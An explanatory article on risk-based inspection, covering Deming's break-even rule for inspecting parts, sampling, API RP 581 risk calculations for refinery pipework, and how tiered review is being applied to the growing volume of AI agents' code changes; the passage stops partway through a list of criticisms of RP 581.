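# Risk-based inspection: matching review effort to the consequence of failure

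## Why inspection effort is varied

Risk-based inspection is a method for deciding how closely to check each of many items. It gives the most checking to items whose failure would have the worst consequences and is likely enough to matter, and little or none to the rest. Engineers use it for pressure vessels and pipework, auditors use similar reasoning to choose which accounting entries to test, and software firms have recently begun applying it to the work of AI systems.

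A simple example with invented figures shows why inspection effort is varied. A factory makes steel bolts on a single line. Of every 1,000 bolts, 900 go into park benches and 100 hold down the lids of pressurised tanks. The fault rate is 2% in both groups, since the bolts are identical until someone packs them. A faulty bench bolt costs $20 (a repair visit), and a faulty tank bolt costs $50,000 (a leak and a shutdown).

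Suppose the factory now checks 10% of everything. Inspectors examine 90 bench bolts and 10 tank bolts. Even if they spot every fault in the bolts they check, on average they will find 1.8 of the 18 faulty bench bolts, which saves $36, and 0.2 of the 2 faulty tank bolts, which saves $10,000. About $90,000 of tank damage still occurs. If they used the same 100 checks on the 100 tank bolts, they would prevent all $100,000 of tank damage and miss the 18 faulty bench bolts, which would cost $360. The 10% rule uses 90% of the checks on bolts that account for less than half a percent of the expected loss.

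### The basic terms

*Inspection* means examining an item to find defects before they do harm. People who work with code or documents usually call it *review*. The *defect rate*, written p, is the share of items of a given kind that are faulty, so p = 0.02 for the bolts. For equipment already in service, engineers instead use the *probability of failure*, the chance that the equipment fails within a stated period, usually a year.

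The *consequence* is the loss if nobody catches the defect or failure, measured in money, injuries or another stated unit. *Risk* is the expected loss, calculated as probability multiplied by consequence. One tank bolt carries a risk of 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 and one bench bolt a risk of 0.02 × $20 = $0.40, so one tank bolt carries as much risk as 2,500 bench bolts. If only one in ten million of a better supplier's tank bolts were faulty, each would carry a risk of half a cent, less than a bench bolt's, even though a failure would still cost $50,000.

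(Multiplying in this way treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A firm that the larger loss would bankrupt has good reason not to see them as equal, and it may want to check such items more than the product alone suggests.)

A *tier* is a class of items that all receive the same amount of checking. The factory that checks every tank bolt and no bench bolts has two tiers. The *catch rate* is the share of existing defects that a human or automated reviewer finds. The example used a catch rate of 100%, which is generous. At 80%, checking all the tank bolts would prevent $80,000 of loss rather than $100,000, which is still about ten times what the same inspectors would save by spreading their checks evenly.

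### Uniform rules and what they assume

*Uniform inspection* applies the same rule to every item, usually to check everything, check a fixed share, or check at fixed intervals.

Car makers test every engine, as Baudin (2012) notes in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*. Similarly, many software teams have long had a colleague approve each change before it joins the shared code. Inspecting every item means that the only defects that get through are those the inspectors overlook, but the work grows with the number of items, even when most of them are trivial.

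Inspecting a fixed share of items cuts the work to, say, a tenth of what full inspection takes. Inspectors choose the items at random, so each defect has the same one-in-ten chance of being inspected, whether it would cost $20 or $50,000.

Fixed inspection intervals suit equipment that stays in use and wears out. For example, a caretaker checks fire extinguishers every month, and a plant opens its pressure vessels every five years. If damage is equally likely to start at any time in a five-year cycle, the next inspection is two and a half years away on average. That delay is the same for a vessel of chlorine as for a vessel of water, although a chlorine leak would do far more harm.

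All of these rules assume that one defect costs about as much as another. When that is true and the defect rate is much the same everywhere, a uniform rule is hard to improve on, because no item deserves more attention than another and nobody has to spend time estimating consequences. An outsider can also easily confirm that a firm followed a uniform rule, and an employee with a deadline cannot get an item moved to a lighter inspection class. Uniform rules work poorly when the costs of defects differ by a factor of thousands. A factory that checks all 1,000 bolts is safe, but it pays for 900 bench-bolt checks that together prevent $360 of loss, or 40 cents a check.

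### The objection to mass inspection

Quality managers have a more basic objection to mass inspection. It finds defects only after the process has made them, and it does nothing to improve the process. W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician whose ideas shaped post-war manufacturing, wrote in *Out of the Crisis* that "the quality, good or bad, is already in the product" (quoted in Hunter's *Inspection is too late*). He advised managers to remove the need for mass inspection "by building quality into the product in the first place", as the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points* words it.

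The complaint is a good one, and a similar one is made about software. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) suggests that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. But the complaint is about how much checking a process should need, while tiering is a way to decide where to do the checking that remains.

The bolt factory can improve its production line and still target its inspections. If its engineers improve the line until only 0.5% of bolts are faulty, the expected loss per thousand bolts falls from $100,360 to $25,090, far lower than under the 10% rule. The tank bolts still account for more than 99% of the remaining loss, so an inspector with 100 checks to spend should still spend them there. Baudin observes that hardly anyone now disputes the principle of building quality in, but final inspection and testing never disappeared from manufacturing.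 Deming did not want to eliminate inspection everywhere either, and had a cost rule for when to inspect.

Inspection also provides data about the process, as Hunter points out, and the objection does not apply to this use. The results can show that something has gone wrong and needs investigating, or whether an attempted improvement worked.

### AI agents and their outputs

The same question has become urgent for AI agents, a newer kind of process. In its research, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines an *AI agent* as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, like running code, calling outside software services or sending messages to other agents. The OECD, an intergovernmental body for economic policy, similarly describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy. Agents differ from the chatbots of a few years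 ago, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) calls simple question-and-answer machines. An agent can act on its own mistake, so harm does not depend on a person believing the mistake and acting on it, as it does with a chatbot.

An *agent output* is a unit of work from such a system, such as a command, a code change, a payment or a message. How the work is divided into units is partly a matter of choice. Anthropic's researchers counted individual tool calls, or single uses of a tool, when they studied how thousands of customers used agents. GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, counts *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of code changes that people can discuss, accept or reject. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a survey of evidence on coding agents, Bhati (2026) warns that such counts are fragile because an agent can inflate the number of pull requests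 by making many small ones.

A workable unit of review is the smallest piece of work that a reviewer could accept or reject separately and that could do harm by itself. For example, an agent fixing a bug may open thirty files, run the tests several times and finish with one pull request. Opening files changes nothing, so the pull request is the output to review. If the agent also runs a command that deletes a database table, that command is another output to review, because reviewing the pull request later would not restore the table.

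Outputs from one agent can differ in consequence. Bhati contrasts a documentation edit with a database migration (moving stored data into a new structure) or a change to the code that handles payments. Bhati proposes counting a change as finished only when it has passed every check required for its class. A payment change might need many more checks than a documentation edit. Bhati concludes that review should be "risk-adaptive" rather than uniformly manual or uniformly automated, but bases this proposal on other people's studies and did not test it.

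### Why volume forces the question

A team can review every change, without ranking them, as long as it produces no more code than its members can read. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, argues that nobody planned this balance. It held because experienced engineers read code faster than junior engineers wrote it, but agents now write code far faster than anyone can read it.

Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), which took the figures from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report. Over the year, developers uploaded code 17.9 billion times, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe*. These counts show how much there is to check, but not how much of it is faulty.

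Figures from single firms show the strain more directly. Anthropic (2026), describing how it rebuilt its code storage system, reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. (A change is *merged* when it joins the shared code.) If a person spent ten minutes reading each of 30,000 changes, the work would take 5,000 hours, or a full working day for 625 people, every day. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time reviewing code, or some 34 minutes of an eight-hour day. At that rate, the same reading would need roughly 8,900 people. Houck also reports that the size of the median pull request has risen by 64%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that code volume at the company has risen while the share of changes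 that receive timely review has fallen.

There is some evidence that the queue has moved downstream. Bhati cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who estimated that autonomous agents raised commits (saved sets of edits) by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Testing and integration also come between a commit and a release, so the gap does not measure the review bottleneck alone. But it is consistent with writing code having sped up much more than the later stages.

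A firm in this position can hire reviewers, slow its agents down, automate some of the reviewing, or give some outputs more attention than others. This last option is called tiering, and in practice firms combine it with automation.

### Full review, sampling and no review

Under *full review*, a reviewer examines every item in the tier. Under *sampling*, a reviewer examines a share of the items, preferably chosen at random, and the rest go ahead unexamined. Under *no review*, all items go ahead unexamined.

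Reviewing a sample of items stops few individual defects, but it can reveal a rise in the defect rate. If reviewers check 10% of items and catch 80% of the defects in them, they stop only 8% of all defects. But if a fault in the process spoils twenty items, the chance that reviewers find at least one of them is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or about 81%. Sampling therefore suits items whose individual defects are tolerable but whose defect rate somebody needs to watch. If a tier has no review, its owners learn that the defect rate has risen only when complaints or losses arrive.

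Inspection effort includes automated review as well as human review. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) describes how the team behind Anthropic's coding agent uses a program to classify changes by risk and determine whether each needs approval from no one, one person or two. Some parts of the code always require human approval. Automated tests and AI reviewers examine every pull request, so it would be a mistake to treat a change in the lowest risk class as unreviewed just because no person reviewed it.

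### Checking before release and checking afterwards

The timing of a check matters as well as the amount of checking. Holding each item until a reviewer accepts it *before release* can prevent harm altogether, but it delays every item, including those without defects. Checking items *after release*, once they are in use, avoids this delay, but a defect does damage from the moment of release until someone notices and corrects it.

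The usefulness of checking afterwards therefore depends on whether anyone can undo the item, and how fast. A team can withdraw a faulty code change within minutes if it has prepared to do so. A payment to a stranger's account may never come back, and nobody can unsend an email full of customer records. Checking outputs like these afterwards can limit repeats of the same error but does little about the first loss.

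The Claude Code team uses both kinds. Tests, automated review and any human approval come before the merge. After the merge, the company's own staff try the change first, behind a switch that can turn it off quickly. The team then releases it more widely in stages, and the author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and reverse the change if they find any. Wang acknowledges that each layer of checks misses some problems, so the team invested in making mistakes quick to undo. Quick reversal lowers the consequence of a defect. A change that would cost $50,000 if it ran unnoticed for a week might cost $500 if someone reverses it within the hour, and it may then no longer need a person to review it.

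## The break-even rule for inspecting an item

Whether a $500 mistake justifies a review depends on how often it occurs and what the review costs. In *Out of the Crisis*, Deming combined these three quantities in a rule for factories that buy parts and build them into a product. Checking one part costs k₁. If an unchecked part is defective, the factory has to take apart, repair and retest the finished product, which costs k₂. The factory should check every part if the defect rate p is higher than k₁/k₂, and no parts if it is lower. The ratio k₁/k₂ is the *break-even defect rate*, at which a check costs as much as it saves.

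### Deriving the rule

Deming also counts a cost k for finding a good part to replace a defective one. A factory that checks every part pays k₁ for each one, plus k for the share p that are defective, so its average cost per part is k₁ + pk. A factory that checks no parts finds the same defects when it tests the finished product, and then pays for both the repair and the replacement, an average of p(k₂ + k) per part. The first cost minus the second is k₁ − pk₂, so full checking is cheaper whenever pk₂ is greater than k₁. The replacement cost k cancels because the factory needs a good part either way.

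If a factory checks a random fraction f of its parts, its average cost per part is p(k₂ + k) + f(k₁ − pk₂). This cost changes linearly with f, so it is lowest when the factory checks either all of its parts or none, even when p is near the break-even rate. This is why people call the rule the *all-or-none rule*. At exactly the break-even rate, any amount of checking costs the same.

If a part costs $1 to check and a missed defect costs $200 to correct later, the break-even defect rate is 1/200, or 0.5%. At a defect rate of 1%, a delivery of 1,000 parts contains ten defects on average. Leaving them in costs $2,000, while checking every part costs $1,000. (Both figures exclude replacement parts, which cost the same either way.) Checking half the parts costs $500, and the five expected defects in the other half cost $1,000, for a total of $1,500. At a defect rate of 0.2%, the two expected defects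 cost only $400, so checking every part for $1,000 isn't worthwhile.

The table keeps the $1 check and the 1% defect rate and changes only the loss from a missed defect.

| Loss from a missed defect (k₂) | Break-even defect rate | Average net gain per check | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 5% | −$0.80 | Check none |
| $200 | 0.5% | $1 | Check all |
| $2,000 | 0.05% | $19 | Check all |
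| $20,000 | 0.005% | $199 | Check all |

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells Deming's case of a television maker that tested every circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit later cost $30, so testing would break even if 1% of circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. The average test saved less than half a cent. Each television had 60 circuits, so the firm was wasting nearly $18 per television, which Deming put at almost a tenth of the manufacturing cost.

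The right policy can also change as a process improves. Deming advised a firm that paid 7 cents to check a rod before coating it, and lost $15 when a bad rod spoiled the finished product. Because 1% of the rods were bad, he told the firm to check them all, and said it could stop checking if the rate fell to 1 in 300.

### What the rule assumes

The derivation deals with one kind of part at a time. It assumes that the factory has spares and tests every finished product, and that a defective part always makes the product fail this test while a good part never does. Because of the test, k₂ covers only the cost of repairs inside the plant. Without it, k₂ would also have to include the cost of any harm the defect does to the customer.

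Looking at one part at a time can hide how quickly small defect rates add up. Deming's example is a car boot with 70 welded seams. A welder who fails on one seam in 2,100 is doing very well, yet about one boot in 30 will leak.

The most demanding assumption is that p is known and stable. Deming wanted the process to be in *statistical control*, meaning that the defect rate is constant and the number of defects varies from lot to lot only by chance. Factories check this with a *control chart*, which plots the defects found in regular small samples and marks the range expected from chance alone. A point outside the range suggests that the process has changed. SPC for Excel warns that this monitoring has to continue even when the rule favours no inspection.

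In 1985, Papadakis, a supervisor in quality systems and inspection technology, compared the rule with several cases from manufacturing. Practice in these cases followed the rule, and where it called for 100% inspection, the inspection saved money. In several cases, though, the process had still not improved enough after a long time, so full inspection had to continue indefinitely. These few selected cases show that factories can use the rule profitably, but not how often it gives the right answer. Papadakis also stressed that no batch made while the process was out of control should reach the inspector, a condition that many firms will struggle to meet.

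### Imperfect reviewers and false alarms

Deming's formula assumes that a check catches every defect. If a check catches only a fraction s of defects, it saves s × p × k₂ on average, and the break-even rate rises to k₁/(s × k₂). For the $1 check and the $200 loss, a catch rate of 80% raises the break-even rate from 0.5% to 0.625%.

A low catch rate can cancel what looks like a comfortable margin. In another of Deming's examples, an office pays 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct an error later, and one transaction in 1,000 contains an error. The break-even rate is one in 2,000, so checking everything seems to save twice what it costs. But Deming also warned that people who check such work may find only half of the errors. In that case a check saves 0.5 × 0.001 × $500, or 25 cents, which is exactly its cost. For critical work he preferred to have two people do the calculation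 separately and let a machine compare the results. (Reviewers also tend to miss more when defects are rare, so s may fall as p does.)

Reviewers also reject good items. Suppose that a reviewer wrongly flags a share a of the good items, and that each false alarm costs c in rework and delay. The net gain from a check is then

s × p × k₂ − k₁ − a × (1 − p) × c.

Suppose the reviewer who catches 80% of defects also flags 2% of good parts, and each false alarm costs $15. False alarms then add about 30 cents to the cost of a check and raise the break-even defect rate again, to about 0.81%. If 0.7% of parts are defective, checking loses 18 cents a part instead of gaining the 12 cents it would without false alarms.

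### When reviewer time is short

The rule assumes that a firm can buy as many checks as it wants at k₁ each. But often it has a fixed number of reviewers and more worthwhile checks than they can do. The reviewers then save the most by checking items in order of expected saving per minute of review, starting with the highest.

The figures below are invented. An office has one reviewer, who catches 80% of errors, costs 50 cents a minute and has 480 minutes a day.

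| Document | Number waiting | Error rate | Loss per error | Minutes per check | Saving per check | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 30 | 1% | $5,000 | 20 | $40 | $2 |
| Invoice | 100 | 3% | $500 | 3 | $12 | $4 |
| Expense claim | 200 | 2.5% | $50 | 1 | $1 | $1 |

Every check in the table saves more than it costs in reviewer wages, so under the break-even rule the office should review all 330 documents, which would take 1,100 minutes. A reviewer who starts with the contracts, because a contract error costs most, gets through 24 of them and saves $960. Reviewing the invoices first takes 300 minutes and saves $1,200, and leaves time for nine contracts, which save another $360.

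Nobody reviews the expense claims, even though reviewing them would pay for itself, because each minute would save $2 if spent on a contract instead. The real cost of the reviewer's time is therefore $2 a minute. At 50 cents a minute, claims are worth checking if more than 1.25% contain errors, but at $2 the threshold rises to 5%. A shortage of reviewers therefore raises every break-even rate in the office, and hiring another reviewer lowers them.

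### Why a sample can be worth its cost

If p is stable and known, sampling can't be justified on cost, because the straight line in the derivation is always lowest at one end or the other, which means inspecting everything or nothing. Deming had a further argument against sampling, which Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, a master's thesis about a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, traces to a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943. When a process is stable, the number of defects in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot, just as a run of heads from a coin known to be fair doesn't change the odds on the next toss. Inspectors can remove the defects they find in the sample, but they learn nothing about the parts they did not check.

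Deming objected particularly to published sampling tables that ignore cost. In one of his examples, testing an assembly costs $24, fixing a defective one later costs $780, and 2% of assemblies are defective. The break-even defect rate is 3.1%, so the factory should test none of them. Following the plan in a standard military table would double the minimum cost.

All of this depends on p being constant. If the defect rate differs from lot to lot, a bad sample is evidence of a bad lot. Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, accepted that a producer with a stable process of acceptable quality should let every lot through uninspected, but in his experience a varying rate is usually the more realistic assumption, and sooner or later a process goes out of control. Sampling every lot is then needed to protect against the bad lots the process makes before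 anyone notices.

An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the part that costs $1 to check and $200 to put right arrives in lots of 1,000. In nine lots out of ten, 0.1% of the parts are defective. In the tenth, a worn tool has spoiled 5% of them. Nobody can tell from outside which lot is which. The average defect rate is 0.59%, just above the break-even rate of 0.5%, so the all-or-none rule favours checking everything, at $1,000 a lot. (Checking nothing would cost $1,180.)

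Suppose inspectors check 50 parts from each lot, and check the remaining 950 only if they find a defect. They will let most of the good lots through and stop about 92% of the bad ones. The average cost, including the defects they miss, is about $415 a lot, compared with $280 if they knew in advance which lots were bad. If every lot had the same 0.59% defect rate, the same sampling plan would cost about $1,127 a lot, which is more than checking everything. Sampling helps only where the lots differ, since the average defect rate and the costs of inspecting a part and missing a defect are the same in both cases.

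Deming allowed for this. When the quality of deliveries swings unpredictably, which he called a state of chaos, he recommended simple rules by Joyce Orsini. The factory checks everything if k₂ is at least 1,000 times k₁, and nothing if it is less than ten times k₁. In between, it checks a sample of 200 and inspects the rest of the lot only if the sample contains a defect. In the example, this would cost about $530 per lot. Deming's defenders and critics can therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often a real process is stable enough for all-or-none inspection.

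The sample size does not need to be exact. Hald calculated that, for one common type of plan and large lots, a sample half or twice the ideal size raises the avoidable cost by no more than about 14%. Hald concluded that choosing the right model of the process was more important than knowing its parameters precisely.

### How good the estimates have to be

Puntel objected that firms seldom have the figures the rule needs. To estimate p, a firm has to inspect many parts before it can decide whether to inspect, and it has to repeat this from time to time because p may change. The cost figures come from several departments, and the same analyst can get completely different answers by counting slightly different things. An unsure analyst may overstate k₂ to be safe, and then 100% inspection becomes the usual practice.

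These difficulties matter less when an item is far from the threshold. With a $1 check and a 1% defect rate, checking pays if a missed defect costs more than $100. A manager who cannot say whether the loss would be $5,000 or $50,000 can still be sure it is more than $100. Close to the threshold, the estimates determine which policy is cheaper, but the two policies cost nearly the same. Deming said he would choose full inspection in this case because it gathers information fastest.

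Puntel also argued that Mood's theorem counts against control charts as much as against sampling plans, since charts use samples too. This argument is less convincing because the theorem holds while the defect rate is constant, and control charts are meant to detect changes in that rate. Inspectors who sample lots whose quality varies rely on the same logic.

### Where the rule works badly

Some losses have no agreed price. Deming thought repairs and replacements were only a small part of the cost of a defective product reaching a customer. The larger part was the business lost when that customer went elsewhere and told other people, which he considered impossible to estimate. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, likewise called the formula "simple and logically unimpeachable" except that the cost of accepting a defect is hard to assess. When p is 1%,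 a manager can usefully avoid this problem by asking only whether the loss exceeds k₁/p. But when p is one in a million, a $1 check pays only if a missed defect costs more than $1 million, and the manager has to decide whether to value an injury or a ruined reputation at more than that.

Sampling also works poorly when defects are very rare. Baudin gave the example of a part that arrives in daily lots of 1,000, with three defects in the last million. Today's lot has a 99.6% chance of having no defects. If inspectors check 260 parts and find no defects, the chance that the rest are all good is 99.7%. They would have to check 760 to reach 99.9%. Baudin preferred to build simple gauges and mistake-proofing devices into the production line, where they apply to every part without adding labour. At this level of quality, even one defect is strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed,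 and the customer should then check every part until the problem is solved.

A perfect record does not prove that p is zero. If a missed defect would cost $1 million and a check costs $1, a firm that wants to stop checking needs to know that fewer than one item in a million is defective. To be 95% confident of this from inspection alone, it would have to check about three million items and find no defects. The worse the consequence, the more evidence a firm needs before it can safely stop checking, and for the most serious consequences it may never handle enough items to collect that evidence.

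The rule also adds up losses one item at a time, which can be badly wrong when defects occur together. For example, a tank might have two relief valves, either of which can release the pressure by itself. If both are defective, the tank bursts and the loss is $1 million. Each valve has a 1% chance of being defective. If the defects are independent, both valves are bad in one tank in 10,000, and the expected loss is $100 a tank. If half of the defects come from bad batches that supply both valves on a tank, both are bad in about one tank in 200, and the expected loss is about $5,000 a tank. Each valve's defect rate is 1% in either case, so an inspector who looks only at p cannot see the difference.

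When defects come in batches and an inspector finds one bad valve, the others from its batch have a much higher chance of being bad than the usual 1%. The inspector should use this higher rate in the formula, and may need to check the whole batch, including valves already in use.

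## Risk-based inspection of pressure equipment

A refinery has to reapply the break-even rule to each pipe over time because pipes keep corroding. A pipe's probability of failure might be negligible in its fifth year and 1% in its twentieth, so the owner has to decide when to inspect as well as whether to. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, publishes the best-known method for making both decisions.

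### From condition to risk

Kaley (2025), in *Sunsetting API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Semi-Quantitative Methodology*, recalls that in 1993 refiners could rank inspections only by equipment condition. Condition is a proxy for the probability of failure and does not account for the consequence.

Reynolds (1995), in *Risk-Based Inspection Improves Safety of Pressure Equipment*, cited a review of the 170 largest property losses in oil and chemical processing over thirty years. Mechanical failure caused more than half of them, and pressurised equipment accounted for over 80% of those failures. Reynolds, an engineer at Shell who helped lead API's work on risk-based inspection, suspected that even good inspection programmes concentrated on equipment that was likely to leak and neglected equipment whose failure would be disastrous.

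API began a joint project with oil and chemical companies in the early 1990s. *Examining the Latest Changes to API RP 581 Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (Kaley, 2016) explains that the sponsors wanted methods that inspectors and plant engineers could use without being experts in probability. The project produced two documents, API RP (recommended practice) 580 and RP 581. RP 580 sets out principles and minimum guidelines, but *Statistical Risk-Based Inspection* (Gul, 2025) points out that it contains no calculations. The calculations are in RP 581, whose latest edition, *Risk-based Inspection Methodology* (API, 2025), runs to 692 pages.

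In Reynolds's version, a refinery first ranks whole process units on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and consequence. This takes two to four hours per unit, and the result is coarse, since a single cell can hold very different risks. But the sponsors were still surprised to find units of similar design in quite different cells. One might be closer to houses, for example, or hold more flammable material. Engineers then do the full calculation for the units that rank highest.

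### Calculating the probability and the consequence

RP 581 counts any leak or rupture that lets the contents escape as a failure. Topalis, Smialkowski and Cornic, in *3rd Edition of the API 581 RBI Standard*, give the formula for its probability at time t:

probability of failure = generic failure frequency × management systems factor × damage factor at time t.

The *generic failure frequency* is how often equipment of this type fails across the industry. The *management systems factor* adjusts this frequency for how well the plant manages safety. The *damage factor* adjusts it for the condition of the particular item, based on how fast it is corroding or cracking and what past inspections have found. Only the damage factor grows as the equipment ages.

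To estimate the consequence of a failure, engineers consider four sizes of hole, from a quarter-inch leak to a full rupture. For each size, they estimate how much material would escape and whether it would burn, explode, poison people or disperse harmlessly, and they weight these outcomes by their probabilities. They express the result as an area of damage or a financial loss. API's *Risk-Based Inspection Methodology* (2016) gives simpler equations for common refinery fluids and a more rigorous method for any mixture.

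Reynolds described a hypothetical 12-inch pipe at the top of a column that separates propane. If the pipe failed, an explosion might destroy 25,000 square feet of the plant. The table below uses that area for a full rupture, invented areas for smaller holes, and RP 581's generic frequencies for a pipe of this size.

| Size of hole | Failures per million years | Area destroyed (sq ft) | Frequency × area |
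|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter inch | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| 1 inch | 20 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 4 inches | 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Full rupture | 0.6 | 25,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | 30.6 | | 35,400 |

The average failure destroys about 1,157 square feet (35,400 divided by 30.6). Full ruptures make up 2% of the failures but 42% of the expected damage, so an engineer who looked only at the most common leak would badly underestimate the risk.

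### When the inspection falls due

Suppose the pipe's wall is 0.375 inches thick and thins by 0.003 inches a year, and nobody has inspected the pipe since it was new. The plant's management is average, so the management systems factor is 1. The damage factors here are invented, but they rise with wall loss as the real ones do.

| Year | Wall lost | Damage factor | Probability of failure per year | Risk (sq ft per year) |
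|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 1 | 0.003% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 8% | 10 | 0.03% | 0.35 |
| 15 | 12% | 100 | 0.31% | 3.5 |
| 20 | 16% | 340 | 1.04% | 12 |
| 25 | 20% | 600 | 1.84% | 21 |

The owner sets a *risk target*, the highest risk it will accept from one item. If the target is 12 square feet a year, the inspection is due in year 20. A badly managed plant with a factor of 2 would reach the target about three years sooner. A water pipe with the same corrosion might never reach it, because its failure would do so little damage.

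Like the break-even rate in Deming's rule, the target sets the threshold for inspection, but the two need not agree. If each square foot destroyed costs $2,000, this owner is accepting an expected loss of up to $24,000 a year from one pipe. A $10,000 inspection that removes most of that loss would pay for itself well before year 20. An owner who wants the cheapest plan has to calculate the target from costs, and one who is worried about injuries may want it lower still.

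### What an inspection changes

API RP 581 notes that inspecting a component reduces uncertainty about how much damage it has, but does not reduce its risk. Inspecting a pipe, for example, does not change its thickness.

The calculated risk can still fall a long way, and an example shows why. The corrosion rate of 0.003 inches a year is only an estimate. Suppose the engineers see a 50% chance that it is right, a 30% chance that the true rate is twice as high and a 20% chance that it is four times as high. By year 20 the pipe would have lost 16%, 32% or 64% of its wall. If its chance of failing in the next year is then 0.01%, 0.1% or 5% respectively, the weighted average is about 1%, as in the table. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that corrosion is four times as fast as estimated.

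An inspector examines the pipe thoroughly and reports that it is corroding at the expected rate. Suppose the inspector would report this 90% of the time when it is true, 9% of the time when the real rate is double the expected one, and 1% of the time when it is four times as high. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities with new evidence, the chance of fourfold corrosion falls from 20% to about 0.4%. The estimated probability of failure drops from 1% to 0.04%, and the risk from 12 square feet a year to 0.4.

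A cursory inspection reduces the risk much less. If it would report the expected corrosion rate 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in the three cases, that result still leaves about a one-in-ten chance that the pipe is corroding at four times the expected rate. The risk falls only to 6.4 square feet a year, and the pipe will soon be due for another inspection.

The inspector might instead find that the pipe is corroding four times as fast. The estimated risk then rises to about 58 square feet a year, and the owner should replace the pipe. Inspection prevents losses by prompting replacements like this one, since a plant that measured its pipes perfectly but never replaced any would have as many leaks as before.

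RP 581 grades inspections from A, "highly effective", to E, "ineffective". In an example from the 2008 edition, reproduced in ReliaWiki's *Probability of Failure*, an inspection for general thinning from inside a vessel earns an A if inspectors remove some of the internal parts, examine 50 to 100% of the surface and measure the wall thickness. The grade depends on the type of damage as well as the effort, because a method that measures thickness well may be poor at finding cracks.

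### Turning the calculation into a plan

Topalis and colleagues describe how planning software finds the date when an item's risk will reach the target. The software then selects the lowest grade of inspection that would keep the risk acceptable until the end of the planning period, and looks up a technique and level of coverage that meet that grade. In the example, an owner who cannot shut the unit down again for six years would need the thorough inspection, because the cursory one leaves too little margin.

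Most items need less attention than the riskiest few. In Reynolds's hypothetical unit of 600 items, 20% of the equipment carries 80% of the risk, so an average item in that fifth carries 16 times as much risk as an average item outside it. Kaley (2009), in *API RP 581 Risk-based Inspection Technology*, says that in most plants 10 to 20% of the equipment carries 80 to 90% of the risk. These figures are practitioners' rules of thumb, and the exact share will differ between plants. A refinery can move inspectors to the riskiest items, give them better instruments, or have them look harder where damage is most likely. It can also reduce the consequence of a failure, for example with valves that isolate a leak.

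The law may limit how far an owner can extend inspection intervals. Topalis and colleagues applied the method to a French gas plant where the rules allow at most six years between inspections and twelve between *requalifications*, which normally include a pressure test with water. Inspectors look over all the equipment at each six-yearly shutdown. The risk calculation can add specific tests or an earlier visit, but it cannot remove an item from the schedule.

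Nuclear operators use similar tiers for pipe welds. The traditional US code requires them to examine a quarter of the welds in the most safety-critical piping. A method from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, sorts the welds by how likely they are to deteriorate and by how much a break would threaten the reactor core. Operators then examine 25% of the high-risk welds, 10% of the medium-risk ones and none of the low-risk ones. If a plant had 100 high-risk, 300 medium-risk and 600 low-risk welds, it would examine 55 instead of 250, though it would still test all of the piping for leaks. The low-risk welds are safe to skip only if the engineers have identified every way they could deteriorate.

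### Whether it has reduced leaks and costs

Kaley writes that risk-based planning has greatly reduced leaks from fixed equipment over thirty years and has often cut inspection costs, because plants drop unnecessary inspections and replace some internal ones with checks from outside. Kaley has worked on the method for much of that time and knows the industry well, but is also an advocate of the method. The period began with new US rules on process safety, which were meant to prevent the same accidents, so a fall in leaks since then cannot alone show how much risk-based inspection contributed.

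In *The Pitfalls of Risk Based Inspection*, Clarke (2016), who visited plants for Zurich Insurance, writes that risk-based inspection is more effective when firms apply it well. But insurers' most common worry is that a client will adopt it to save money. Applied correctly, it may increase the amount of inspection at first, because the early analysis identifies risky items that nobody has examined properly. Clarke was particularly concerned about old plants whose new owners had borrowed heavily and wanted quick returns.

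It is also unclear whether two competent teams would produce the same plan. In 1999, about half of some 50 UK organisations surveyed were planning inspections by risk, using a wide range of commercial and in-house systems. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, thought that different systems might give very different results for the same plant, so it had its laboratory compare systems on a common set of example cases. HSE's *Risk Based Inspection* (2002) describes the comparison. *Industry survey of risk based life management practices* (2002) found little sign of uniform policy or guidance across industry, and signs that firms lacked the resources and training to use the methods.

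A shared formula removes only some of this variation. Suppose a second team assesses the propane pipe in year 20 and is more confident about the corrosion rate. It gives the expected rate an 80% chance of being right, the double rate 15% and the fourfold rate 5%. With everything else unchanged, it estimates the risk at 3.2 square feet a year instead of the first team's 12. The first team would inspect now, while the second could wait for years. Both teams did the arithmetic correctly, and only inspecting the pipe would show which is right.

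### Criticisms of the calculation

Some critics reject the calculation altogether. Henk Helle, a corrosion specialist, called a paper on it *Five fatal flaws in API RP 581*. Users who accept the general approach have had more specific complaints, several of which concern the way the first two editions handled thinning. Engineers looked up the damage factor in a table, using the fraction of the wall lost and the inspection history. Topalis and colleagues list what the industry thought was wrong with this table:

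- It fixed every other input at an average value, which suited some equipment badly.
- It ignored the minimum thickness in the item's design, so the risk calculation could clash with the ordinary engineering check.
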